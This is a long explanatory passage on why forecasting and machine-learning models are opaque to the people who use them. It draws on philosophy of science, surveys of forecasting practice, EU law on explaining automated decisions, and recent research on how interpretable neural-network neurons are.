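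FAITH was not opaque to experts. Armstrong and Shapiro worked through its mathematics, which took a long time because of poor documentation and needless complexity, and found no inconsistencies. They did find consequences that a user who could read the formulas might have noticed. FAITH calculated the best level of advertising by multiplying several quantities, including competitors' market share. That share is zero for a monopoly, so the formula implied that monopolies should never advertise. More worryingly, when they ran the model on the data its advocates supplied, they could not reproduce the advocates' predictions. The average error was twice what the advocates had claimed.

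They then fitted a straight line to FAITH's own predictions:

S = 20.7 + 0.6A

S is the market share that FAITH predicted, in percent, and A is advertising in millions of dollars. With $10 million of advertising, the line gives 26.7%. The line accounted for 98% of the variance in FAITH's predictions, and any manager could have used it. This resembles the smoothing and ARIMA example, except that the line only approximates FAITH. It also doesn't show how FAITH arrived at its numbers. Rudin raised the same objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

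Armstrong and Shapiro chose FAITH because it had serious defects, and they warned readers not to take it as typical. The case shows that a sophisticated company can pay for years for a model that none of its users can explain, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Experts can be in this position too. James Tobin, a Nobel laureate in economics, once served on the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. According to the economist Arnold Zellner, whom Green and Armstrong cite, Tobin said that he and the other members distrusted complicated economic models because they could not understand how the models worked or make sense of the results. Tobin preferred a simple model that fitted on the back of an envelope because he could understand it, though he had no great confidence in it either.

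Green and Armstrong also report a study in which Soyer and Hogarth asked 90 economists from leading universities to interpret standard summaries of regression results. About two-thirds of the economists' answers to three relevant questions were substantively wrong. Economists know how to calculate a regression, so they must have had trouble drawing conclusions from the results. A manager who learned to reproduce every ARIMA forecast might have the same trouble.

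Surveys cover many more companies than these cases, but they mostly don't measure whether managers understand the models. Wilson and Daubek (1989), in *Marketing Managers Evaluate Forecasting Models*, found that marketing managers rated surveys and opinion polls as the most important forecasting methods, and autoregressive and Box-Jenkins methods as the least important. The managers may have rated Box-Jenkins low because they did not understand it, had no use for it, or thought it inaccurate. The last explanation has some support, because managers in the same study tended to rate a method as important if they believed it was accurate.

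In *Forecasting practice*, Winklhofer, Diamantopoulos and Witt (1996) reviewed 35 surveys and six case studies from the previous quarter-century and found that Box-Jenkins was among the least familiar quantitative methods. In a 1984 survey of manufacturing firms, half of the people who prepared forecasts, and who would have had to explain them to managers, had heard of exponential smoothing but had no working knowledge of it. Winklhofer and colleagues found relatively little research on the managers who used the forecasts.

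Later surveys found that familiarity rose and then fell. *Forecasting Practices in US Corporations*, a 1994 survey of 500 companies, found that managers knew quantitative methods better than in the past but did not use them more. The main obstacles they named were a lack of relevant data and low organizational support. *The Evolution of Sales Forecasting Management* (2006) compared forecasting executives with those in surveys from the previous 20 years and found that familiarity had fallen.

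In a more recent study (2023), Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 370 managers, mostly of small firms, and interviewed 20 practitioners and consultants. Only 28% of the managers said that their firms always used systematic methods, meaning statistical or machine learning methods with room for human judgment, and 44% said that their firms rarely, if ever, used them. Of the firms that rarely or never used them, 92 gave reasons. The most common was that the firm was too small to employ or hire a specialist (52 firms), followed by unfamiliarity with the methods and software (40). Only 11 said that they did not trust commercial forecasting software.

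These numbers come from a small minority of the more than 10,000 people the researchers contacted, so they may not hold for companies in general. Interviewees said that most users of forecasts, and even some providers, lack a technical background, which is a particular problem with the latest machine learning methods. They also described forecasters who secretly changed a model's parameters, or the length of the sales history, until they got the forecast they wanted. The managers at National Beverage had done much the same with FAITH half a century earlier.

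A manager who ticks "familiar" on a questionnaire may know only the name of a method. Green and Armstrong, whose definition of simple forecasting requires that users can understand the process, propose a more direct test. They would ask users whether they understand the method, how the parts of the model fit together and how a forecast would help them decide, and then have them explain it. The number of variables doesn't matter. The managers' forecast of 106 could pass this test as simple if the analyst presents it as a weighted average, but fail if it is presented as ARIMA(0,1,1).

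## Opacity as a relation between a system and a person

A manager with a degree in statistics might easily understand a forecast from an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. Whether a forecast is opaque seems to depend on what the person looking at it knows, and the most frequently cited definition of opacity makes this dependence explicit.

### Humphreys's definition

The definition comes from a dispute over whether computer simulations raise any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that they do, and gave opacity as the first example. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and the agent is usually a person. Applying the definition requires specifying a process, an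 agent and a time. A model can therefore stop being opaque to a manager who learns the missing elements, for example by taking a course.

Humphreys did not list the relevant elements, because they depend on the kind of process. They can also depend on the person. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential to the justification, while another finds it trivial enough to leave out.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, is more specific. An element might be a step in turning inputs into outputs, and it is relevant if the person knows it and can cite it to explain another step or the final output. Zednik presumably means that the person could cite the element once they knew it, because on a literal reading people would already know every relevant element, and nothing would ever be opaque to anyone.

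Someone explaining the forecast of 106 could cite last month's sales of 120, the previous forecast of 100, the weight of 0.3 and the rule for combining them. The analyst knows all four. The managers know the sales and probably the previous forecast, but not the weight or the rule, so the calculation is opaque to them. Knowing half the elements is not enough to make it transparent, although Humphreys remarks that readers could easily define partial opacity.

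In Humphreys's stronger sense, a process is *essentially* opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because computers run so many calculations so fast that no person or group could reproduce them in practice. According to Humphreys, this was new in the 1940s, because no earlier way of automating the step from theory to application had put parts of that step completely out of human reach.

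Zednik takes "impossible" here to depend on practical limits such as time, money and computing power. The sales model is therefore opaque to the managers but not essentially opaque to them, because they lack only an afternoon's teaching and nothing in their nature prevents them from understanding it. The model is not opaque to the analyst in either sense. If the company used a deep neural network instead, the network might well be essentially opaque to both the managers and the analyst.

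Better mathematics can also remove opacity. Humphreys's opponents, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, imagined that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by long computation. Humphreys replied that the opacity would then disappear. The analyst does something similar on a small scale by rewriting ARIMA(0,1,1) as a weighted average, which lets the managers calculate the same number more easily.

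### Which elements are relevant?

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition is unclear because people can divide a computation into elements in many ways. A climate simulation could count as one long computation, a series of updates to the state of the atmosphere, or an enormous number of single additions. If the elements are large, there are few of them and a scientist may know them all, in which case the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, no scientist can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

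The sales model raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The analyst's software may have tried hundreds of weights before it settled on 0.3. If every trial is relevant, the model is opaque even to the analyst, who never looked at them.

One could reply that people's own aims determine what is relevant to them. Beisbart points out that a process would then not be opaque to anyone who didn't care about its elements. For example, it would be opaque to a curious employee but not to a manager who only wants to know how many boxes to produce.

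Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more definite version in 2018, in which a process is opaque to a person who does not have access to, and cannot survey, every step of its justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that the person cannot check by hand that the result is correct. The idea of a survey comes from a debate about the four-color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer that checked more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a person to check in a reasonable time. The forecast of 106, by contrast, takes one line to check, so it is not opaque in this sense to a manager who has the formula and can use it.

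Müller thinks the emphasis on justification is useful because people worry about opacity when they have to explain and justify their decisions. For example, a manager who orders materials for 106 boxes may have to defend the order to the finance director, and pointing to the software's output is a weak defense.

Beisbart defines opacity as how difficult it is for humans in general to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif compares these accounts by whose knowledge they consider. Humphreys allows for agents of any kind, including machines, while Beisbart considers only humans. Zednik and several others consider particular people with particular knowledge and aims. Beisbart's account cannot distinguish the managers from the analyst, since they are all human, but Humphreys's and Zednik's can.

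### What each role needs to know

Zednik holds that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person. Different people also need to know different elements of the system, and Zednik groups these people by role. This partly answers Beisbart's worry about arbitrary interests, because a person's job is a firmer basis than their curiosity for determining what they need to know.

The roles come from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which identifies six. Its example is a bank that uses machine learning to assess loan applications. The creators built the system or own it. Operators are the staff who deal with applicants, enter their details and receive the output. Executors are the senior employees who decide how the bank acts on that output. The applicant is the decision-subject, and earlier applicants whose records the creators used to train the system are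 data-subjects. Examiners audit or investigate the system, for example on behalf of a regulator. One person can have several roles.

To work out what each role needs to know, Zednik uses four questions from David Marr, who studied vision and published an influential account of explanation in cognitive science in 1982. For the forecast of 106, they are:

- **What** does the system do? It turns sales of 120 and a previous forecast of 100 into 106.
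- **Why** does it do that? Zednik means the regularity in the world that the system tracks. In past sales, about 30% of a surprise has tended to last, and the rest has faded.
- **How** does it do it? It takes a weighted average.
- **Where** does it do it? The calculation runs on the analyst's laptop.

The next table puts the people in the invented company into these roles, with the question that Zednik considers most important for each.

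| Role | In the sales company | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The analyst | How, and sometimes where |
| Operator | The analyst, who enters the sales and reads off the forecast | What |
| Executor | The managers | Why |
| Decision-subject | Perhaps warehouse staff whose shifts depend on the production plan | Why |
| Data-subject | Nobody, if the model uses only monthly totals | Why |
| Examiner | An auditor, if the company appoints one | Why |

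The managers are executors, because they make decisions informed by the model. According to Zednik, executors need to look "out" at the world rather than inside the system. If a loan system produces a risk score of 0.794, the executor must know that this means high risk, but not how the system calculated it. Tomsett and colleagues similarly doubt that information about a system's inner workings makes much difference to executors who do not also operate it. Explanations of its outputs matter more to these executors.

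If this is right, the managers don't need to know how the model works, even though they complain that they can't say. They need to know that about 30% of a surprise tends to last, and the analyst can tell them this in a sentence. This doesn't explain why customers bought the extra 20 boxes, but Zednik's "why" requires only a regularity, not its cause.

It can still be important to know which regularity a system has learned. Zednik retells a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It classified the pictures correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under clouds. An officer who knew what the network did but not why would have trusted it even when the weather made its classifications wrong.

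Managers often do more than an executor does, because they also adjust forecasts by hand. A manager who wants to add 15 boxes for Christmas needs to know whether the model already accounts for Christmas, which is partly a question of how the model works. At National Beverage, the drinks company that subscribed to FAITH, managers changed the model's inputs until they liked the result, which made them operators too.

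The boundaries between roles can also be unclear. When Tomsett and colleagues discussed a system that advises doctors on treatment, they could not agree whether the executor was the doctor, who acts on the advice, or the patient, who has the final say.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, criticize such schemes for confusing what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnosis, although they need very different explanations. An auditor may want the same detail about individual cases as a developer but lack the developer's training. People's needs also change as they get used to a system.

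Suresh and colleagues instead describe people by three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A person can have each type of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A sales manager may have little formal knowledge of models but extensive personal knowledge of sales, while the analyst may have the reverse. If the manager remembers the March when a competitor's factory closed, an explanation that starts from that event might work better for the manager than one that starts from the equation.

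This also accounts for differences between people with the same role, such as a manager who has studied statistics and one who hasn't. Zednik acknowledges such differences in a footnote but sets them aside.

### Burrell's three forms and their remedies

Burrell's 2016 article starts from the causes of opacity rather than from people's roles.

If a company or government keeps an algorithm secret, the remedy is to let someone inspect it. When the owner has a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping spammers from learning how a spam filter works, a regulator or independent auditor could examine the code in confidence.

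If people lack the technical knowledge to follow an algorithm, the remedy is education. Burrell had in mind broad efforts, such as teaching programming concepts in schools and training journalists who report on algorithms, but a company could also educate people on a small scale.

Neither remedy works if the opacity comes from the scale and mathematics of machine learning. A network trained to classify handwritten digits adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, and nothing in that process makes the weights correspond to steps a person would recognize, such as looking for a loop at the top of a 9. For such cases, Burrell discusses using fewer inputs, testing the outputs for unfair patterns, and avoiding machine learning for some critical decisions.

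The managers' case is one of technical illiteracy, since the model is in a shared folder and the analyst can explain it. Burrell warns that people often confuse technical illiteracy with the opacity of machine learning itself. Both look the same to someone who can't follow the model, and the difference becomes clear only when a trained person tries to. A programming course would help someone read a neural network's code, but Burrell points out that understanding the algorithm in action, as it operates on data, is a further challenge. With the sales model, by contrast, an analyst who can read the code can also explain why it produced 106.

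"Illiteracy" may be too narrow a word. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, before a competent person can finish reviewing the previous version. A forecaster who refits separate models for 350 stock items every month could have a milder form of this problem, even if each model is simple.

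Some opacity also fits none of Burrell's forms well, such as the opacity caused by FAITH's poor documentation or the pharmaceutical firm's lost manual. Nobody was necessarily hiding anything in either case, and the remedy would have been better documentation.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that in all of Burrell's forms of opacity, somebody is not in a position to understand the model. Fleisher therefore defines a model as transparent, and as interpretable, to a person if that person can understand it well enough. People understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information in that explanation. A manager who can work out what the forecast would have been after sales of 90 boxes would understand the forecast in this sense, but one who has merely memorized "30% of the surprise" would not.

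### Can a simplified explanation help?

If understanding comes in degrees, an explanation might help without being exactly true. Suppose the analyst tells the managers that each forecast moves "about a third of the way" from the last forecast to the latest sales. A manager who uses exactly a third would get 106.7 rather than 106, but would still understand the forecasts better than before.

Researchers in explainable AI rely on much larger simplifications. One popular method, LIME, explains a single output of a complex model. For a rejected loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, for example with a higher salary or less debt, and runs each through the original model. It then fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The equation shows which features made the most difference. In one case,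 LIME showed that a model for distinguishing wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

The law and business scholar Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold". They argue that an explanation made after the fact may not give the actual reasons for a prediction, so people get "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model. Fleisher attributes a similar suspicion to Rudin and reconstructs the objection in three steps: the explanation calculates something different from the original model, it sometimes gives different answers, and an explanation with both faults probably does not provide much understanding.

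Fleisher accepts the first two claims but rejects the last, because scientists routinely gain understanding from false models. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, and a more accurate equation is available, but students who learn the law still understand something about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These simplifications let them focus on one causal pattern, in which bats that return favors do better in the long run.

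Such falsehoods, which philosophers call idealizations, help when they make a model simpler, show which factors make no difference, or direct attention to the pattern of interest. Fleisher argues that LIME's equations can do all three. But Fleisher concedes that anyone can invent a simple model that is plainly false, so simplicity proves little by itself. The explanation must also match the original model closely, at least for cases like the one it explains.

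Armstrong and Shapiro's straight line for FAITH shows the limits of this defense, because it gave some understanding of FAITH's behavior but none of its faults. The line closely matched FAITH's predictions, and a manager could have used it to see how those predictions would change with more advertising. But nobody could have learned from it that FAITH's formula implied that a monopoly should never advertise.

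Critics could reply that the omitted parts are often the important ones. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues this about complex AI systems. It says that simple substitutes leave out interactions between many factors, and it describes the resulting explanations as plausible rationalizations that match what people expect causes to look like.

Exact explanations can also be hard to understand. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites evidence from education that slightly simplified explanations often teach people more than precise ones they can't follow. In the study itself, users in a care setting found correct technical explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples. Experts consulted for the study worried instead that an AI system that writes friendly explanations might make things up, which could be fatal in medicine. *Leveraging Mental Models for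 Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same dilemma with software that detects fake reviews. Users may find explanations that reflect the model faithfully opaque and arbitrary, while the ones they find helpful may have little to do with what the model did.

The managers are in a better position than the people the critics worry about, because their analyst can compare any simplified explanation with the real equation, say how far off it is, and give the equation itself to anyone who wants it. When nobody understands a model, people can test whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs, but they have no complete account of the model to compare it with.

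### Whose understanding the law protects

European courts have faced a similar question about formulas. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

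The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, would not be concise and intelligible enough for the person affected, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The right is meant to let people check and contest the decision, and few people could do that with only a formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that believes the information includes trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

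Even if the formula contained every relevant element, the decision might still be opaque to the customer in Humphreys's sense, because the customer would have the elements on paper without knowing them. The ruling allows simplified explanations, provided they describe what the company actually did. Fleisher similarly argues that if a bank tells an applicant their income was too low when it refused the loan for another reason, it has not given them the explanation they are owed.

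Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough that deployers, the organizations and professionals who use the systems, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand, including information about the system's accuracy and limitations. If the deployer of a credit-scoring system is a bank, the system could satisfy Article 13 and still be opaque to loan applicants. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the deployer.

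Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An ordinary sales forecast normally falls outside both rules. Monthly totals for a product are not personal data, and the forecast is not used to decide anything about an individual. Sales forecasting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a method as simple as exponential smoothing may not even count as an AI system under the Act. This could change if the company used a model to predict what each customer would buy and pay, and let it refuse them credit automatically. Those customers could then demand an explanation they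 could understand, but the managers would still depend on the analyst being willing to give them one.

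## Interpretability, and models whose workings nobody knows

The managers in the invented company can ask the analyst how the sales model works. Suppose the company replaced that model with a large neural network. The analyst could still hand over the code and every parameter, but neither the analyst nor the engineers who built the network could say why it forecast 106 boxes.

### Lipton's tests for a transparent model

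Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguished three properties they might mean. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the procedure that fitted it.

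A small ARIMA model is easy to simulate. The ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast of 106 takes one multiplication and two subtractions. Each forecast depends on the one before, so a person starting with only five years of monthly sales would have to repeat the step 60 times, which would take an hour at most. A neural network with 200 million parameters, which is small by current standards, needs very roughly one multiplication per parameter. At one multiplication a second, day and night, a single pass would take more than six years.

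Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacities are too limited for this to matter much. The test does not inherently favor any type of model. A linear regression with 100,000 inputs would be harder to simulate than a neural network with a dozen units. A large model can also take only a few steps to make each prediction. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have over a million endpoints, but a person needs to answer only 20 questions to reach one.

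The ARIMA(0,1,1) model is decomposable too. Its inputs are sales and errors, and its one parameter sets how much of each error carries over into the next forecast. The ARIMA(1,1,1) model is less decomposable, because the latest sales figure appears in all three of its terms. Lipton warns that even weights with an obvious meaning can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

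In a neural network, nobody assigns a meaning to the parameters between input and output. But the inputs are often easier to understand than those of a linear model, because networks tend to work on raw data, while a linear model may need heavily processed inputs to match their accuracy. For example, an analyst who feeds a regression the seasonal difference of the logarithm of sales gives up some decomposability for accuracy.

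Mathematicians can prove that the fitting procedure for an ordinary linear regression will arrive at a single best solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. For exponential smoothing, the analyst can try every weight from 0.01 to 1 and look at the errors. Fitting is a little less certain for ARIMA models that use past errors, since two programs can settle on slightly different coefficients. Lipton wrote that the fitting methods for neural networks were powerful, but that researchers did not understand how they worked and could not guarantee success on a new problem. Engineers have gained a lot of practical experience since 2016, but they still have no guarantee like the one for linear regression.

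Later authors have used Lipton's terms with different meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, arranges the properties as levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person could simulate a network of three units whose weights have no clear meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network with published parameters could arguably meet that definition, although Lipton gave neural networks as the example of models that lack algorithmic transparency.

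The sales model does well on all of Lipton's tests, but the managers still can't explain it. Lipton has in mind a person who can do the sums and read the notation. The tests therefore distinguish the sales model from a large neural network, but they don't capture the difference between the managers' understanding of the model and the analyst's.

### Having an explanation and understanding it

*What is Interpretability?* (Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, 2021) argues that neural networks are as explainable as anything else. The input, the parameters and the rules of calculation together imply the output, and philosophers of science have long accepted derivations like this as explanations. A more complicated system still has an explanation, though it is longer and fewer people can understand it.

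They use the word "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that somebody finds easier to understand. When the analyst rewrites ARIMA(0,1,1) as a weighted average, the interpretation is exact. LIME's simple equation for a rejected loan application is only an approximate interpretation.

If they are right, "opaque to experts" is a misleading description of a neural network with published parameters, because the experts have an explanation but do not understand it. Under Fleisher's standard, which requires people to be able to use an explanation, the description is not misleading. An engineer with a printout of 200 million parameters could find out what the network would have forecast after sales of 90 boxes only by running it again.

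The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", but the distinction is useful in practice. Directors who demand that a vendor disclose everything about a neural network may get everything and still not understand it. They would need a shorter account of what the network does, which the vendor may not have.

### Visible numbers, unknown function

A very small network shows how people can see every number in a model and still miss what the numbers do together. This one forecasts next month's sales from this month's, using two units:

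A = sales − 100, or 0 if that is negative

B = sales − 120, or 0 if that is negative

forecast = 100 + 0.5 × A − 0.5 × B

Sales of 110 give a forecast of 105, and sales of 120 give 110. Sales of 150 also give 110, because A is then 50 and B is 30. The network never forecasts more than 110 boxes, but the number 110 appears nowhere in it. The ceiling exists because the two weights of 0.5 cancel once sales pass 120.

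Anyone who experiments with these three lines will soon find their limits. In a large network, thousands of units feed into thousands of others through dozens of layers. The effect of one weight depends on so many others that reading them one by one reveals almost nothing.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency that a model may lack. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, *structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual data and hardware. Even with a sales model, an analyst can have the first two without the third. They may know exponential smoothing and have read the code, but still be puzzled by a forecast because a colleague pasted in last year's sales.

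Engineers can have most of the structural and run transparency they want with a neural network. They wrote the code, which mostly multiplies and adds, and they can record every number it produces. They lack functional transparency because training, not an engineer, produced the algorithm that the parameters carry out.

### Which properties make a model opaque?

People have blamed the opacity of neural networks on many of their properties. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard set out to test these explanations. He asked what experts can say after inspecting a model, so a model does not count as opaque just because a manager lacks the training to understand it.

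Søgaard calls a model *inference-opaque* if experts cannot explain, in general, why its inputs produce its outputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot explain how its training data produced its parameters. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer. For the sales model, the analyst can say that the forecast rose because sales beat expectations, and that the weight is 0.3 because that value gave the smallest errors in past months.

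The test begins with a model that everyone considers transparent and adds one property to it. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity. Søgaard starts with small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. In a product review, for example, it might count the word "good" as evidence that the review is positive and "broken" as evidence that it is not.

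| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values can be any number, not just categories | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not a weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data in sequence | No | Yes, if the order can affect the result |

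Continuity fails the test because Naive Bayes uses probabilities, which are continuous, and people find small examples of it easy to follow. Nonlinearity fails because decision trees are nonlinear. The most common nonlinear step in neural networks, used in units A and B above, also resembles an income tax that starts at a threshold, which most taxpayers can handle.

Instrumentality seems a more likely cause of opacity, since a network's hidden units don't stand for anything the engineers chose. Søgaard replies that scientists often use invented variables. Mass is the product of volume and density, and a decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to read than one that splits on volume and density. People will struggle to say what a hidden unit means if it combines hundreds of inputs, but Søgaard attributes this difficulty to size.

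Size can make a model's output hard to explain. If a short movie review contains four positive words and two negative ones, an expert can say that the four outweighed the two. For a review with thousands of relevant words, a similar explanation would be too long for anyone to hold in mind, even though the classifier is still only adding up evidence. Size can also hide the fact that two models are the same. Ten units in one layer can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders without changing any output, as long as their weights move with them.

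Many engineers would still call a huge Naive Bayes classifier transparent, because they can look up what any one word contributes. They mean what Lipton calls decomposability, while Søgaard's argument is about something closer to simulatability. The philosopher John Zerilli accommodates both views by calling a large linear model intelligible, since people can inspect it piece by piece, but not fathomable, since they cannot grasp it all at once. Søgaard objects that Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity. A rule that outputs "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear, but nobody finds it unintelligible.

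A model can be large without being training-opaque. However many parameters a Naive Bayes classifier has, each is a simple statistic that an expert could compute from the training data. Incremental training, however, does make a model training-opaque. Engineers usually train a neural network on random batches of examples, and its final parameters can depend on the order of the batches. According to Søgaard, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because thousands of examples changed each parameter in an order that nobody recorded. But this history doesn't affect how hard the finished network is to interpret, since a random number generator could in principle have produced the same two parameters.

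One could object that the properties make models opaque in combination. Søgaard answers that some other methods, such as certain collections of decision trees, are large, instrumental and incremental but aren't known for inference-opacity. Søgaard also reports finding no inference-opaque small model in the literature, but admits that this evidence doesn't prove size is the only cause. Søgaard doesn't say how many parameters make a model opaque, and there is probably no sharp threshold.

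An ARIMA model with four coefficients, fitted to the whole sales history at once, has neither of the properties that Søgaard found sufficient for opacity. But a linear regression with 5,000 inputs, covering prices, promotions and weather for every store, would be inference-opaque even though it isn't a neural network.

Making such models smaller is of only limited help in understanding them. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a neural network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000. Søgaard compares simplified explanations to summaries of a novel, since a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full-page one.

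### What researchers now know about neurons

Søgaard's argument is about what experts can see by inspecting a model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also experiment on the parts of a network, especially its neurons, which are units like A and B. In late 2026, several of them reported that neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed.

The older, more pessimistic view grew partly out of work on an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such cases by *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, asking what a single neuron means is of little use. Many researchers instead trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model.

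Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that this was mostly a mistake. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire and helped produce the early evidence, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Neurons also start responding to additional, related inputs as training goes on. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which seems unrelated to anyone who has not watched the neuron develop.

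Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion published parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit treated each direction, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. The auditors did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable.

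The two results are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three depending on taste.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports a less subjective test. AI agents experimented on the neurons of another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. A second AI system then read the description and judged whether a passage of text would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Predicting the level of activation for every word was harder. When the researchers replaced neurons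 with simulations based on the descriptions, they recovered 73% of the recoverable performance. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron pushed a model towards the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron made the same contribution each time, though someone who looked only at the questions would think it had two unrelated jobs. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

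Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see where a model stores facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So even if each neuron is readable, a researcher who wants to explain one answer has to work out the combined effect of many neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that how much these combinations matter is still an open question.

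Each prediction depends on a very large combination of neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested and make its predictions only slightly worse. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same standard to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and the largest needed about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to examine the largest model's neurons for one token.

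This fits Søgaard's conclusion about size. In Lipton's terms, the new findings suggest that language models are far more decomposable than people thought, but they do not make large models simulatable.

The findings also concern only some of a network's parts. Language models have attention layers as well, which move information between positions in the text, and all the layers read from and add to a shared set of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects unrelated concepts to be packed together in the residual stream but not in neurons.

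Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone who can describe most of a network's neurons may still be unable to explain most of what the network does with them.

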